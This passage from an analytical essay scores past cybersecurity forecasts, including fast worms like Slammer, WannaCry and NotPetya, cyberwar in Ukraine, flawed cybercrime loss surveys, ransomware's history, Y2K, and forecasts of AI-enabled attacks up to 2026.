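| Michelangelo (1992) | Right: the virus was real and struck | Right | Far too high | Right on the few machines it hit |
| "Cyberwar Is Coming!" (1993) | Right: armies rely more on information | None beyond "the 21st century" | Too high so far | Wrong in Ukraine, where mass and attrition still matter |
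| Fast worms (2002) | Right at first, then such worms became rare | None; the first came within months | Right on speed, too high on harm | Right |
| Cyberterrorism (after 2001) | Wrong | Vague, but soon | Far too high | Wrong: terrorists did not get the tools |
| Conficker (2009) | Right: millions of infected machines | The worm changed on April 1, but no attack came | Right on infections, far too high on harm | Partly right: it sought new orders, which turned out to be for fraud |
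| Cyber Pearl Harbor (2012) | Right: attacks on infrastructure increased | None | Not reached | Partly right: hackers have cut power, but not derailed trains or poisoned cities |

The alarms were most often wrong about size and least often wrong about direction. The two that gave an exact date took it from the malware itself. These alarms are included because they are famous, so the table can't show how often cyberthreat forecasts fail in general. A warning that came true without attracting much attention would be less likely to make the list.

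### Slammer

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver warned in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (2002) that a well-designed worm could infect most vulnerable machines on the internet in a few minutes to an hour, and that an even faster design might need only tens of seconds. They also thought a slower, stealthier worm could take control of ten million machines. They argued that anyone who controlled a million could bring down news sites and online shops, steal passwords on a huge scale and perhaps play a significant part in a war.

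Staniford and colleagues used the same epidemic formula that Wang's team later applied to Bluetooth viruses, and fitted it to Code Red, a worm that spread among web servers in July 2001. The worm's speed depends on K, the number of new victims each infected machine finds per hour at first. Early on, the number of infected machines doubles every 0.69/K hours. They estimated K at about 1.8 for Code Red, which gives a doubling time of 23 minutes, although a later paper by some of the same researchers gave 37 minutes.

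On January 25, 2003, a worm called Slammer began spreading among computers running Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that it doubled every 8.5 seconds. That corresponds to a growth rate, K, of about 290 per hour, some 160 times the estimate for Code Red. At that pace, one infected machine would grow to 75,000 in a little over two minutes. Slammer took somewhat longer because its copies soon clogged the networks they spread through, but it still reached more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes.

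The columnist Bradner (2003) noted that the forecasters had met some skepticism when their paper came out and were now "more than vindicated". They were right about how fast a worm could spread and that people would be unable to respond in time. Many sites began blocking Slammer's traffic within an hour, which relieved their networks, but by then the worm had already infected almost everything it could.

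The Slammer worm did real but scattered harm. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) lists canceled flights, failures in part of Bank of America's cash machine network and the loss of data-entry terminals at an emergency call center in Bellevue, Washington. Most long-distance internet carriers appeared to stay stable. The damage was limited partly because few computers ran the vulnerable software, and only about 75,000 were known to be infected. Networks could also recognize the worm's traffic easily and block it without cutting off much else. The worm carried no instructions to destroy or steal anything, so all the disruption came from the flood of copies it sent.

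Slammer's author could have included a destructive payload but chose not to. Moore and colleagues thought that a malicious payload or a more widespread flaw would have made the worm far worse, and there is no reason to doubt it. So the internet's survival in 2003 is only weak evidence that fast worms were harmless.

### Why fast worms became rare

Moore and colleagues then forecast that attackers would treat fast worms as standard tools and would see even small groups of vulnerable machines as attractive targets. In March 2004 a worm called Witty seemed to prove them right. It infected only about 12,000 machines, all running one company's security products, and gradually corrupted their disks. But within a few years such worms had become unusual.

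One likely reason is the firewall, a filter that can refuse connections a computer did not ask for. A worm like Slammer spreads through such connections. In August 2004 Microsoft released an update to Windows XP that turned the firewall on by default, and home internet routers also increasingly blocked unrequested connections. If nine in ten vulnerable machines refused them, each infected machine would find victims a tenth as fast, and the number of machines infected by a worm like Slammer would double every 85 seconds instead of every 8.5. That is still too fast for people to react to. The greater benefit is that most of the vulnerable machines would be out of reach from the start.

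Automatic updates helped by removing the flaws that worms exploited. Microsoft had released the patch for Slammer's flaw six months before the worm appeared, but tens of thousands of machines still didn't have it. Code Red provides a rough measure of how much patching can do. When the worm became active again on August 1, 2001, its spread rate, K, had fallen from 1.8 to 0.7. Staniford and colleagues inferred that owners had fixed more than half of the vulnerable servers during the 11 days it was inactive. Those owners had just been through a famous outbreak and had to install the patch themselves, whereas automatic updates also protect people who have never heard of the flaw.

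Attackers' aims changed too. A worm that floods the internet attracts attention and slows the machines it infects, which is bad for an attacker who wants to rent them out. The Storm botnet, which sent a lot of spam in 2008, recruited new machines by email instead.

These changes came at about the same time, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. White and colleagues had already found in 1995 that changes in computers, more than antivirus software, determined which viruses became common. The Brain virus, for instance, spread when people started their PCs from floppy disks and faded once PCs had hard disks. Similarly, the conditions that had let Slammer spread largely disappeared, without any need for the "Center for Disease Control" for worms that Staniford and colleagues had proposed.

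Each of the new defenses had gaps. Conficker spread four years after the firewall became the default, largely through office networks and USB drives, which the firewall did little to protect. Many organizations also put off updates because they feared a patch would break something they relied on.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

The two worst outbreaks came within about six weeks of each other in 2017. WannaCry, which the US and British governments attributed to North Korea, was ransomware that spread by itself. It used an exploit that the US National Security Agency had developed and unknown hackers had leaked. Microsoft had issued a patch in March, two months before the outbreak, but WannaCry still infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted about a third of the health service's hospital trusts, which canceled thousands of appointments.

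NotPetya, which the same governments attributed to Russia, followed in June. Its operators put it into an update of a Ukrainian accounting program, so it arrived through automatic updates, one of the defenses that had made worms rarer. It then spread through company networks using the same leaked exploit and passwords it found on infected machines. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not recover their files. Its operators seem to have been targeting Ukraine, but it also crippled multinational companies with offices there, including the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Merck.

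Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, puts the combined harm at more than $10 billion. A White House estimate put NotPetya alone above that amount, so even the order of magnitude is a little uncertain. The six largest corporate losses that *Wired* listed in 2018 total about $2.3 billion. The rest of the White House figure therefore depends on smaller losses and on guesses about companies that published nothing. Such totals can also include sales that were delayed rather than lost.

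These attacks were disasters for their victims but small compared with what the warnings had predicted, since $10 billion is about what the world economy produced in a little over an hour in 2017. The outcome could have been worse. WannaCry slowed sharply on its first day because a security researcher registered a web address he had found in its code, not knowing that this would act as an off switch. Forecasters should not count on future attacks having such a switch.

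### Why there has been no catastrophe

Martin gives three explanations in *Does the digital security equilibrium hold under AI?* for why the much-predicted catastrophe hasn't happened. He expands on them in the Blavatnik School of Government's *The Digital Security Equilibrium*.

Martin first argues that societies do not entrust human safety entirely to computers. When Britain's air traffic control system failed by accident in August 2023, airlines canceled many flights, but planes already in the air landed safely using backup communications and manual flying. Trains should likewise stop if their signals fail. An attacker can therefore cause chaos in transport much more easily than deaths. Martin concedes that hospitals are the exception. He cites a University of Minnesota estimate that ransomware attacks led to the deaths of 42 to 67 American Medicare patients between 2016 and 2021. The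 true number is hard to establish because the patients were already seriously ill, and the estimate covers only Medicare.

Martin also argues that only a few attackers have the most destructive capabilities, and that they are cautious. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear program in 2010, took years of preparation, skilled people and some luck. States capable of such an operation also have to consider how the victim would retaliate. This is the weakest of the three explanations for 2017, because North Korea did not have to develop WannaCry's most powerful component, which someone had leaked, and Martin himself calls both attacks reckless.

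Finally, Martin says, the same tools serve attackers and defenders. Both scan the internet for unpatched systems, for example, and the outcome depends on who does it better and whether the systems' owners act on the warnings. He describes the balance so far as uneven but "broadly at least neutral". That seems plausible, but he offers no measure of it, so it's unclear what, short of a catastrophe, would count as evidence against him.

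The political scientist Thomas Rid was a more radical skeptic. In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012), he defined cyberwar as a potentially lethal, instrumental and political act of force carried out through malicious code, and found that none of the famous cases qualified. His follow-up, *More Attacks, Less Violence* (2013), pointed out that code can't hurt people directly. An attacker has to take over a machine that can, such as a train or a chemical plant, and each one is different. The Wilson Quarterly (2012) summarized his view of Stuxnet as proof of how much money and inside knowledge such an attack takes.

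Rid's practical argument, about machines, is stronger than his definition of war. Stone (2013), in *Cyber War Will Take Place!*, objected that force does not have to be lethal to count as an act of war. NotPetya was political and did billions of dollars of damage, but it might not count under Rid's definition because it is debatable whether it was "potentially lethal". The definition therefore does little to help someone estimate how much harm to expect. The argument about machines is more useful because it explains why a skilled attacker can wipe 30,000 office computers with one program but can't derail 30 trains with it.

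### The war in Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested these ideas. Bateman, Beecroft and Wilde (2022) call the war the largest military conflict of the cyber age. According to the Atlantic Council's *Confronting Russia's Cyber Power* (2025), many Western observers expected all-out cyberattacks, and CISA worried that another attack like NotPetya would spread to companies around the world.

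Russia did carry out large-scale cyberattacks on Ukraine. About an hour before the invasion, its hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems that Ukrainians used to get online, and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe also stopped working. In December 2023, an attack on Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, cut off some 24 million subscribers, many for days, and disrupted air-raid alerts in some places. CNA (2023), a US defense research organization, describes the Russian activity as extensive and notes that skeptics mostly dispute its strategic effect, not its amount.

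That effect seems to have been small. Bateman's *Russia's Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine* (2022) found little apparent military impact, probably for several reasons, including Russian limitations, Ukrainian and allied defenses and the nature of cyber operations. The German research institute SWP reached a similar conclusion after the first year of the war. It explained that commanders find malware hard to combine with an offensive because it takes time to develop, has uncertain effects and may spread beyond its target. SWP judged that cyber operations were still most useful for gathering intelligence. Chatham House's *Why cyber doomsday warnings do more harm than good* (2024) adds that attacks disabled power and communications for short periods but did not cause the total collapse some had feared.

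This supports Martin on safety. When Russian hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, engineers drove to the substations and switched it back on by hand within hours. It also supports him on defense, since Ukraine had years of practice and a lot of help from Western companies. But caution seems to matter less than he thinks, at least for a country under attack. Russia was already bombing Ukraine's cities and had little reason to hold back, yet it still could not cause a digital catastrophe there. Rid's view holds up well, except that the war did include a good deal of what most people would call cyberwar.

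Other conflicts could differ from the war in Ukraine. A missile can disable a power station for months, so Russia did not need to use cyberattacks to do it. A country that wanted to hurt an enemy without firing missiles might try harder to use them. Other countries might also be worse prepared than Ukraine was.

### Restraint that may not last

The war is poor evidence about attacks on the United States or its allies, where Russia did have reasons to hold back. The Liberal Patriot's *The strategic complications presented by cyberwar* suggested in 2022 that American warnings and threats of retaliation may have deterred Russia. This is hard to confirm because nobody outside the Russian government knows which attacks it considered. But if deterrence explains even part of the quiet, attacks could follow when Russia weighs the risks and benefits differently.

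Martin reports that the United States assesses that China could launch devastating cyberattacks but is unlikely to do so outside a serious escalation, most likely over Taiwan. In February 2024, CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI reported that a Chinese state group known as Volt Typhoon had broken into the networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organizations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies concluded from the choice of targets that the group was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis, not mainly spying. China has denied involvement.

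If that is right, the 14 quiet years since Panetta's speech are weak evidence about the danger, because no such confrontation has happened in that time.

In *Bye bye, cyber Pearl Harbor*, Kallberg (2021) agrees that a state that found a way to cripple the whole country would save it for a strategic purpose. But he argues that criminals, vandals and other states are searching the same systems, so if one weakness could bring everything down, somebody less patient would probably have found and used it by now. This is a strong argument against the existence of such a weakness. It is less persuasive against the threat the agencies described, in which one patient group had built up separate access to many organizations over years. Such access could cause serious local failures even if it could not paralyze the country, though defenders can find and remove it, as they have in some cases.

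Deterrence is also limited to attackers with something to lose. Martin notes that nihilistic terrorist groups have long wanted powerful cyber capabilities but have never acquired them. His greatest worry is that AI could help them do so.

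## Why did forecasters err, and which threats did they miss?

Forecasters who warned of phone epidemics, the death of email and a digital Pearl Harbor mostly overestimated the harm. But people reported almost $21 billion in losses to the Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), and most of that money was lost to frauds these forecasters had hardly warned about.

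### Four ways to overestimate

Some forecasters counted malicious files when they should have counted victims. If the growth rates McNamee reported for 2014 had continued for five years, the number of mobile malware samples would have grown about 120-fold, but the number of infections only about threefold.

Other forecasters assumed that defenders would not adapt. John Mozena, for example, did not account for filters when he estimated how much spam each person would get.

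Forecasters can also err by treating a demonstration as evidence of adoption. In a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Zanero (2007) asked where all the worms had gone. He called the research on very fast worms "extremely good" but said the worms themselves had "never incarnated". Slammer was an exception, but he was right that attackers had not made such worms a standard tool.

Many of the people who publish alarming numbers have something to sell. In March 2009 AT&T's chief security officer told a Senate committee in writing that cybercrime revenues were about $1 trillion, or roughly a sixtieth of world output that year. AT&T sold security services. But the lowest figure in a list of such claims from about that time, $560 million, came from someone at Cisco, which also sold security products. The gap is partly a difference in what was measured, since the AT&T figure was for revenues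 and the Cisco figure was for losses. A commercial interest is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't show how wrong a number is, or even whether it is too high or too low.

### How one answer becomes $10 billion

That list comes from *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, in which Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research examined in 2011 how people arrive at such totals. Most of the estimates came from surveys. If a researcher asks 1,000 people about their losses and wants a total for a population of 200 million, each answer stands for 200,000 people. A single person who claims to have lost $50,000 then adds

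$50,000 × 200,000,000 / 1,000 = $10 billion

to the estimate, whether or not the claim is true.

In a 2006 survey of almost 5,000 people about identity theft, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) discarded two answers that did not seem to describe real cases. Including them would have added $37.3 billion to the estimate, roughly tripling it. The FTC's published estimates also varied widely, from $47 billion in 2004 to $15.6 billion in 2006 and $54 billion in 2008.

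In surveys of cybercrime losses, exaggerations and understatements don't cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero while there is no limit to how large a loss they can claim. The problem is worse for rare crimes, because surveys find few victims. If 2 percent of people are victims, a survey of 1,000 finds about 20, and if their losses are as unequal as American wealth, one person accounts for about half of the total. In one survey of 4,000 people, the phishing estimate was based on about three victims. If 1 percent of people are victims and another 1 percent make things up, half of the reported cases could be invented.

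Florêncio and Herley conclude that these surveys can't be trusted at all. The true losses could still have been large. They calculate that a survey of 1,000 people has about a one-in-ten chance of including anyone from the richest 0.01 percent, who hold about 11 percent of the wealth. If cybercrime losses are similarly unequal, even a survey in which everyone tells the truth will usually miss the biggest victims and underestimate total losses, and will occasionally overestimate them by a wide margin.

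### Attacks that do not pay

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), also by Florêncio and Herley, takes up a related puzzle. Many people are careless about security, and a fifth of them use a pet's name or a significant date as a password, but most come to no harm in a given year. The explanation is that a thief who attacks people in bulk has to make a profit on average:

people attacked × chance of success × chance the bank doesn't stop the theft × gain per theft > total cost

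The paper's example is a thief who guesses bank passwords from the names of people's dogs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it costs $1 to find the name of one person's dog, and the thief does this for a million people. One in 1,000 uses the name as a bank password. The bank blocks three-quarters of the thefts, and the remaining 250 bring in $2,000 each. The thief has spent $1 million to steal $500,000. Those 250 people were excellent targets, but the thief couldn't identify them in advance. At 10 cents a name, the same attack would make a $400,000 profit.

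Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (2014) calculates how hard it is to pick targets. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the thief needs to succeed once in every 20 tries, the thief must find some visible trait that is 500 times as common among the good targets as among everyone else. Getting the money out is also difficult, because banks can reverse most transfers once they discover a fraud. Thieves therefore recruit "money mules", who receive the stolen money in their own accounts and send it on by an irreversible method. Each mule can be used for only one or two transfers. Herley concludes that the supply of mules, rather than of stolen passwords, limits this kind of theft.

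This explains the failed alarms better than the idea that the attacks were impossible. It covers only attackers who target many people for money, as Florêncio and Herley acknowledge, so it doesn't apply to spies or vandals. It also depends on costs and payment methods staying as they were. In 2014, Herley gave ransomware a single sentence, correctly saying that it worked best against people without good backups, but a great many organizations turned out not to have them.

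### Seventeen years from paper to industry

Adam Young and Moti Yung had described modern ransomware in *Cryptovirology*, a 1996 conference paper. They knew of an earlier attempt, the AIDS Trojan, which scrambled the names of a victim's files and demanded money to restore them. It failed technically because the program contained the key that undid the damage, so anyone who took the program apart could find the key.

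Young and Yung's version used public-key cryptography, in which one key locks data and a different key unlocks it. The malware carries only the locking key, so a defender who takes it apart finds nothing that helps unlock the data. What one victim receives after paying doesn't help other victims. Young and Yung suggested that an attacker could demand electronic money, and they recommended backups as a defense.

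Young and Yung recalled the reaction in a 2017 article with the same main title. Some listeners agreed the threat was real. Others said the attack offered a criminal nothing more than wiping the disk would, or that no victim would ever pay. An author of books on computer viruses reviewed their 2004 book and found it of "little practical use" to serious students of malware.

The skeptics seemed to be right for a long time, partly because criminals had no good way to collect a ransom. SpiderOak's *The History of Ransomware* describes how this changed. Reveton, which spread through Europe in 2012, posed as the police and demanded a fine by prepaid voucher. CryptoLocker, in 2013, demanded $400 in Bitcoin. It closely followed the 1996 design, and the main thing missing until then had been a means of payment. By 2017 Young and Yung could cite an estimate of $1 billion a year for the whole industry,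 and some criminals were selling ransomware tools to others. Easier payment was probably not the only cause of this growth, since organizations had also come to depend more on their data.

Young and Yung were right about the direction and the mechanism, but they gave no date. A careful forecaster in 2006 would have had good reason to discount their warning, because the attack had been public for ten years and criminals had hardly used it, much like the altered images that fool AI systems today. That judgment would have held for several more years before proving badly wrong. The development to watch was in payments, which few malware researchers were following.

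The 2017 article also calls ransomware only "the tip of the iceberg" and predicts that most attacks of this family will steal information without anyone noticing. This prediction is much harder to score, because a lack of known cases is what we would expect if it were true.

### Fraud with little new technology

The largest losses in 2025 came from methods even less technically novel than ransomware. The averages below are reported losses divided by the number of complaints.

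| Crime type, 2025 | Complaints to the FBI | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |
| Fake technical or customer support | 47,794 | $2.13 billion | $44,700 |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,100 |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | $32 million | $9,000 |
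| All types | 1,008,597 | $20.88 billion | $20,700 |

In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive, a supplier or a lawyer, often from a hacked email account, and gets someone to send a payment to the wrong bank account. In March 2025 a Missouri home buyer wired more than $1.3 million after an email that seemed to come from the title company. A month later a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. The FBI had already gotten the account frozen because of the first case, so the city's bank could recall the money.

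Investment fraud takes longer. Criminals start a conversation by text message or on a dating app, introduce the victim to a fake trading platform, show false profits for a while, and then charge "taxes" and fees when the victim tries to withdraw money. Cryptocurrency versions accounted for $7.2 billion in losses. Organized groups in Southeast Asia run many of these schemes, using trafficking victims as forced labor.

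Reported losses from investment fraud rose 89 percent between 2023 and 2025. Losses from business email compromise rose only 3 percent over the same period, but they are now about three times the losses from all crimes reported to the center in 2015.

These figures are sums of complaints, so a false claim of $50,000 adds $50,000 to the total, not $10 billion. Their main weakness is that many victims never complain. Better reporting could also explain some of the growth, but since 2020 complaints have risen by only about a quarter, while losses have risen fivefold. The FTC also ranks investment scams first, with $7.9 billion in 2025, according to AARP, which represents older Americans. Some victims may have reported to both agencies.

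The ransomware figure is nearly useless as a measure of harm. It normally leaves out lost business, wages, equipment and the cost of outside help, and it excludes attacks reported directly to FBI field offices. Some organizations also report an attack to the FBI without giving any loss. Phishing ranks first by number of complaints, but the losses recorded under it are fairly small. Because phishing is often the first step in another crime, the loss may be recorded under that crime instead.

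Investment fraud is an awkward case for both skeptics and alarmists. Herley argued that defenders should look for attacks they could ignore among those that require effort for each victim, unless criminals were clearly exploiting them at a profit. Investment fraud takes weeks or months per victim, but it is profitable because the average victim who complains has lost over $100,000, forced labor is cheap, and cryptocurrency payments are hard to reverse. More than half of all losses reported in 2025 involved cryptocurrency. Florêncio and Herley's condition for profit still holds, but the numbers that go into it have changed.

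### A review of scenarios for 2025

Few forecasters go back and publish what they missed. In 2018 the University of California, Berkeley, and CNA, a defense research organization, wrote four scenarios for cybersecurity in 2025. Merrill and Weber reviewed them from the Berkeley side in *Cybersecurity futures 2025* (2025). In one scenario, quantum computers spread to many countries and to criminals despite attempts to contain them. In another, data about everyone became so precise that people took on several digital identities. The other two began with security disasters. After one, the world split between rule by technology companies and rule by governments. After the other, it handed its security to an AI network that found intruders and repaired flaws by itself.

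Merrill and Weber say the scenarios were right on two main points. Their teams expected AI and quantum computing to advance in sudden jumps, and they expected governments to treat such technologies as national assets, as the United States has done with computer chips. Merrill and Weber say they underestimated how much fake video and audio would confuse questions of identity, and how quickly the line between governments and companies would blur.

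The forecasters are hardest on themselves about ransomware, calling it "an ironic and unacceptable miss". Ransomware changed through new business models, especially renting tools to less skilled criminals, but they had focused on technology rather than economics. The failure is serious because WannaCry had made ransomware famous the year before they wrote.

The forecasters are too easy on themselves about supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim through a trusted supplier. They list these among the threats they could not have foreseen, citing the SolarWinds attack, which came to light in 2020. But NotPetya had already reached victims this way in 2017.

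It is also hard to give the scenarios much credit for their successes, because they had no probabilities and four very different futures are bound to contain some elements that come true. The admission about ransomware is more informative, because even with four scenarios the teams did not describe how it would grow.

### Which alarms people remember

People still joke about the Michelangelo virus because failed alarms make good stories. Hardly anyone remembers that David Heckerman was right about the volume of spam, or that Mikko Hypponen was right about phone billing fraud, because threats that materialize become part of ordinary life.

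Suppose that 70 of 100 warnings prove false and 30 come true, and that people remember half of the false ones but only a tenth of the true ones. They will remember 35 false warnings and 3 true ones, and conclude that 92 percent of warnings are false instead of 70 percent. These numbers are invented, and nobody has compiled the full record of warnings needed to find the real ones.

Hindsight can also make forecasters look better than they were. Young and Yung's paper is famous because criminals later took up ransomware. Other researchers described attacks in the 1990s that no criminal ever used, and nobody writes retrospectives about those. A list of neglected warnings that came true is therefore no better a sample than a list of failed forecasts that people now mock.

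### The year 2000 bug

Some forecasts may have proved wrong because people acted on them. The best-known example is the year 2000 bug, or Y2K, which was a software fault, not an attack. Thomas (2017) explains that many computer systems stored years as two digits and assumed they belonged to the 20th century. A program that compared dates could therefore place 2000 before 1999.

Estimates of the worldwide cost of Y2K repairs include about $300 billion (The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax*) and about $500 billion (*A Y2K Point of View on Economic and Cultural Developments*). January 1, 2000, passed with only scattered failures, and Quiggin writes in *Y2K* that "everyone claimed victory."

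The United States spent more than $100 billion preparing for Y2K, and the United Kingdom an estimated £20 billion. Those who thought the danger was exaggerated pointed out that Italy, Russia and South Korea spent comparatively little and also had few problems. The economist John Quiggin (2005) concluded that most of the money spent specifically on Y2K was wasted. He accepted that the work prevented some minor problems, but argued that by early 1999 there was enough evidence to justify a cheaper policy of fixing systems when they failed.

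Defenders of the spending had several answers. The CFO's *Y2K aftermath* (2000) argued that Russia and the developing countries depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things went wrong, and it disputed that Italy and Spain had done little. Spending in one country also protected others. Motorola's $225 million budget paid for repairs at its factories abroad, help for its Asian suppliers and overtime to support paging and radio networks in Italy, according to the press report *Computer experts try to explain why Y2K bug's bite wasn't worse*. Not every unprepared country escaped, and *Rankin On Thursday* noted that The Gambia had major problems. Some systems failed even in countries that had prepared, including satellites that Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* said were out of action for hours.

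Comparing countries can't show what would have happened in the United States without repairs, because no country that relied as heavily on computers left its systems alone. A better test would compare similar companies in one country that ran the same software, some with repairs and some without.

The comparison does refute a different forecast, the usual one by late 1999, that large organizations in English-speaking countries had fixed their systems but things would go very badly elsewhere. Official advice warned travelers away from Italy and Russia. The people who made this forecast believed those countries had not done the work, so they could hardly say afterward that the work had saved those countries. John Hamre, the deputy US defense secretary, offered a simpler explanation for the Pentagon's mistake: its analysts may have assumed the rest of the world did business the way Americans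 did.

Anyone who claims that a warning prevented the harm it predicted should be able to say who acted on it and what happened where nobody did. Defenders of the Y2K warnings have a good answer about who acted but a weak one about what happened elsewhere.

### Are cyber alarms usually wrong?

Selective memory affects some alarms more than others. People would remember a forecast of a national catastrophe that came true, and probably who made it. So the poor record of catastrophe forecasts is unlikely to be an illusion, and warnings that led people to prevent the harm explain only part of it. This record still doesn't rule out a rare catastrophe.

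The saying is much less accurate about ordinary crime, where losses reported to the FBI have grown fivefold in five years. Correct warnings about gradual growth are the ones people forget. The saying also doesn't cover harm that hardly anyone predicted. In 2013, someone who had learned from failed alarms to ignore such warnings would have been right about phone worms, but would have had no reason to make backups before the CryptoLocker ransomware appeared.

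## How have forecasts about AI-enabled attacks fared so far?

Researchers have published forecasts about AI-enabled attacks since at least 2018, and the predicted dates for several have now passed. Those forecasts mostly got the trend right but expected it too early. For years there was little evidence that criminals were using AI to break into computers. Then, in the autumn of 2026, several governments reported such attacks within a few weeks of one another.

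### Forecasts made before 2026

The best-known early forecast is *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which Miles Brundage and 25 co-authors published in February 2018. It covered about the next five years. Attackers at the time had to choose between mass emails, which fooled few people, and personal messages, which took time to write. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to weaken this trade-off. They also expected criminals to imitate voices, automate hacking and attack AI systems.

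Voice imitation came first. In 2019 an insurer reported that criminals had used a synthetic voice to get about $240,000 out of a British energy company. But when the forecast's five years ended in February 2023, ChatGPT was less than three months old, and there was hardly any evidence of attackers using AI to run a break-in. The first well-documented case came more than two and a half years later. The prediction about labor has held up well, but the one about attacks on AI systems has done worse, at least for altered images, which criminals still don't seem to use. Brundage and colleagues gave no figure for the harm they expected, so nobody can check whether they got the amount right.

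In July 2023 the email security company SlashNext publicized WormGPT, a chatbot without ChatGPT's restrictions that was for sale on a criminal forum. Security companies and the press warned that such tools would let people with no technical skill write malware and persuasive phishing emails. That October SlashNext reported that malicious phishing emails had increased by 1,265 percent since late 2022. But the Anti-Phishing Working Group's phishing count had dropped suddenly after March 2023. Although the two organizations count different things, an increase that large would probably have shown up at least partly in both counts.

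Hughes and colleagues later examined what criminals wrote about these chatbots. Most of the posts were requests for free access, speculation about the future of hacking, or complaints that the code didn't work without expert help. The researchers found no significant evidence of novices succeeding with the tools. People who said they had built one of the chatbots wrote that it was only an unrestricted ChatGPT, and that anyone could get the same results or better with well-known tricks. They blamed the media for exaggerating it. Interest in such products has declined since early 2024.

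The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) made a more careful forecast in January 2024, saying that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. In British intelligence assessments, that phrase means a probability of at least 95 percent. The NCSC expected the increase to come from better versions of existing methods, such as phishing, and thought more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025.

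The forecast was right about methods, but its predictions about volume and impact are hard to score, even though the NCSC publishes figures. The NCSC handled 429 incidents in the year to August 2025, almost the same as the 430 the year before, but the number it considered nationally significant rose from 89 to 204. So the impact seems to have grown while the volume, by this measure, did not. The figures also can't show that AI was responsible. One of the most damaging British attacks of 2025, on the retailer Marks & Spencer, began with an impersonation, a method criminals used successfully before AI.

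In May 2025 the NCSC extended its forecast to 2027. It judged it highly likely that AI tools would spread to more attackers, and unlikely that fully automated advanced attacks would occur in that period, because skilled people would still have to take part. "Unlikely" means 25 to 35 percent on the same scale, so one such attack would not have proved the forecast wrong. No such attack is publicly known so far, and the tools have clearly spread.

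### Forecasts for 2026

Security companies usually publish predictions at the end of the year. For 2026, Google Cloud expected attackers' use of AI to go from the exception to the norm. Trend Micro expected cybercrime to become fully automated, with AI agents finding and exploiting weaknesses and making money from them without human input. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, more modestly predicted that autonomy would amplify familiar tactics.

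Governments later made similar forecasts. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said AI would fundamentally transform both attack and defense. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they said (Alexander Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

Easterly's prediction came closest, since most of the attacks that governments described in the autumn exploited known weaknesses with ordinary tools, only faster. But it was also the safest prediction, because familiar tactics dominate nearly every year. Trend Micro went too far, since people still pick the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of the bureau's December warning. Google Cloud's prediction may well be true if drafting an email with a chatbot counts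 as using AI, but it is probably false if the AI has to carry out the break-in.

| Forecast | Direction | Date | Size | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues (2018) | Right | Too early for automated hacking | None given | Right about labor, wrong so far about altered images |
| Criminal chatbots (2023) | Right about AI, wrong about special chatbots for criminals | Too early | Far too high | Wrong: novices gained little from them |
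| NCSC (January 2024) | Right on impact, doubtful on volume | Right that advanced uses would wait until 2025 | None given | Right: existing methods improved |
| NCSC (May 2025) | Right so far | Open until 2027 | None given | Right so far: people still direct the attacks |
| Google Cloud, for 2026 | Right | Depends on the definition | Unknown, since nobody has measured the share | Right in part: attackers gained speed |
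| Trend Micro, for 2026 | Right | Too early | Too high | Wrong: people still choose the targets |
| Easterly, for 2026 | Right | Right | None given | Right |
| Five Eyes (June 2026) | Right | Right about when the rise would start | Too early to say | Right so far about speed |

These forecasters were more often vague than wrong about how large the threat would be, so their record looks better than it would if they had given numbers.

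### Signs of slow adoption

The most thorough study of adoption is by Hughes and colleagues at Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde. They ran a keyword search on a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels, and found 97,895 discussions between ChatGPT's release and mid-December 2025 that might concern AI. Two researchers analyzed 3,203 of these closely, and one of them read more than 20,000 others. The team then extended the data to July 10, 2026, for a total of 175,290 discussions, and read 575 from the enlarged set.

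The researchers also had an AI model sort the discussions, and it classified 106 of them as cases of people overcoming a barrier with AI's help. They discarded that count because they found that the model had chosen the wrong category almost every time.

Hughes and colleagues found that forum users who could already program used AI to save time on ordinary coding, often for their day jobs. Beginners got little out of it and were better off with the ready-made scripts that circulate on the forums. The researchers found no credible account of anyone using AI to discover a new vulnerability. AI adoption was most advanced in businesses that were already heavily automated and earned very little per victim or page, such as junk websites that collect advertising money, social media bots and some romance scams. Even there, people complained about having to edit the AI's output.

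Use of AI coding assistants rose sharply on the forums in early 2026, as it did in the software industry, but profits apparently did not. Posters commonly announced a finished AI-assisted project and then complained that nobody would pay for it. The researchers found "no empirical evidence of major structural disruption" to the hacking side of cybercrime up to mid-2026. Writing code had never been the bottleneck for most of these criminals, so making it easier changed little.

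The study covers forums that anyone can join, so it provides little evidence about spies or closed criminal groups. The researchers respond that a useful technique normally produces guides, resellers and imitators on open forums, and they found hardly any. That argument is good for tools people want to sell, but weaker for techniques attackers want to keep secret. The forums have also been losing users, which weakens it further.

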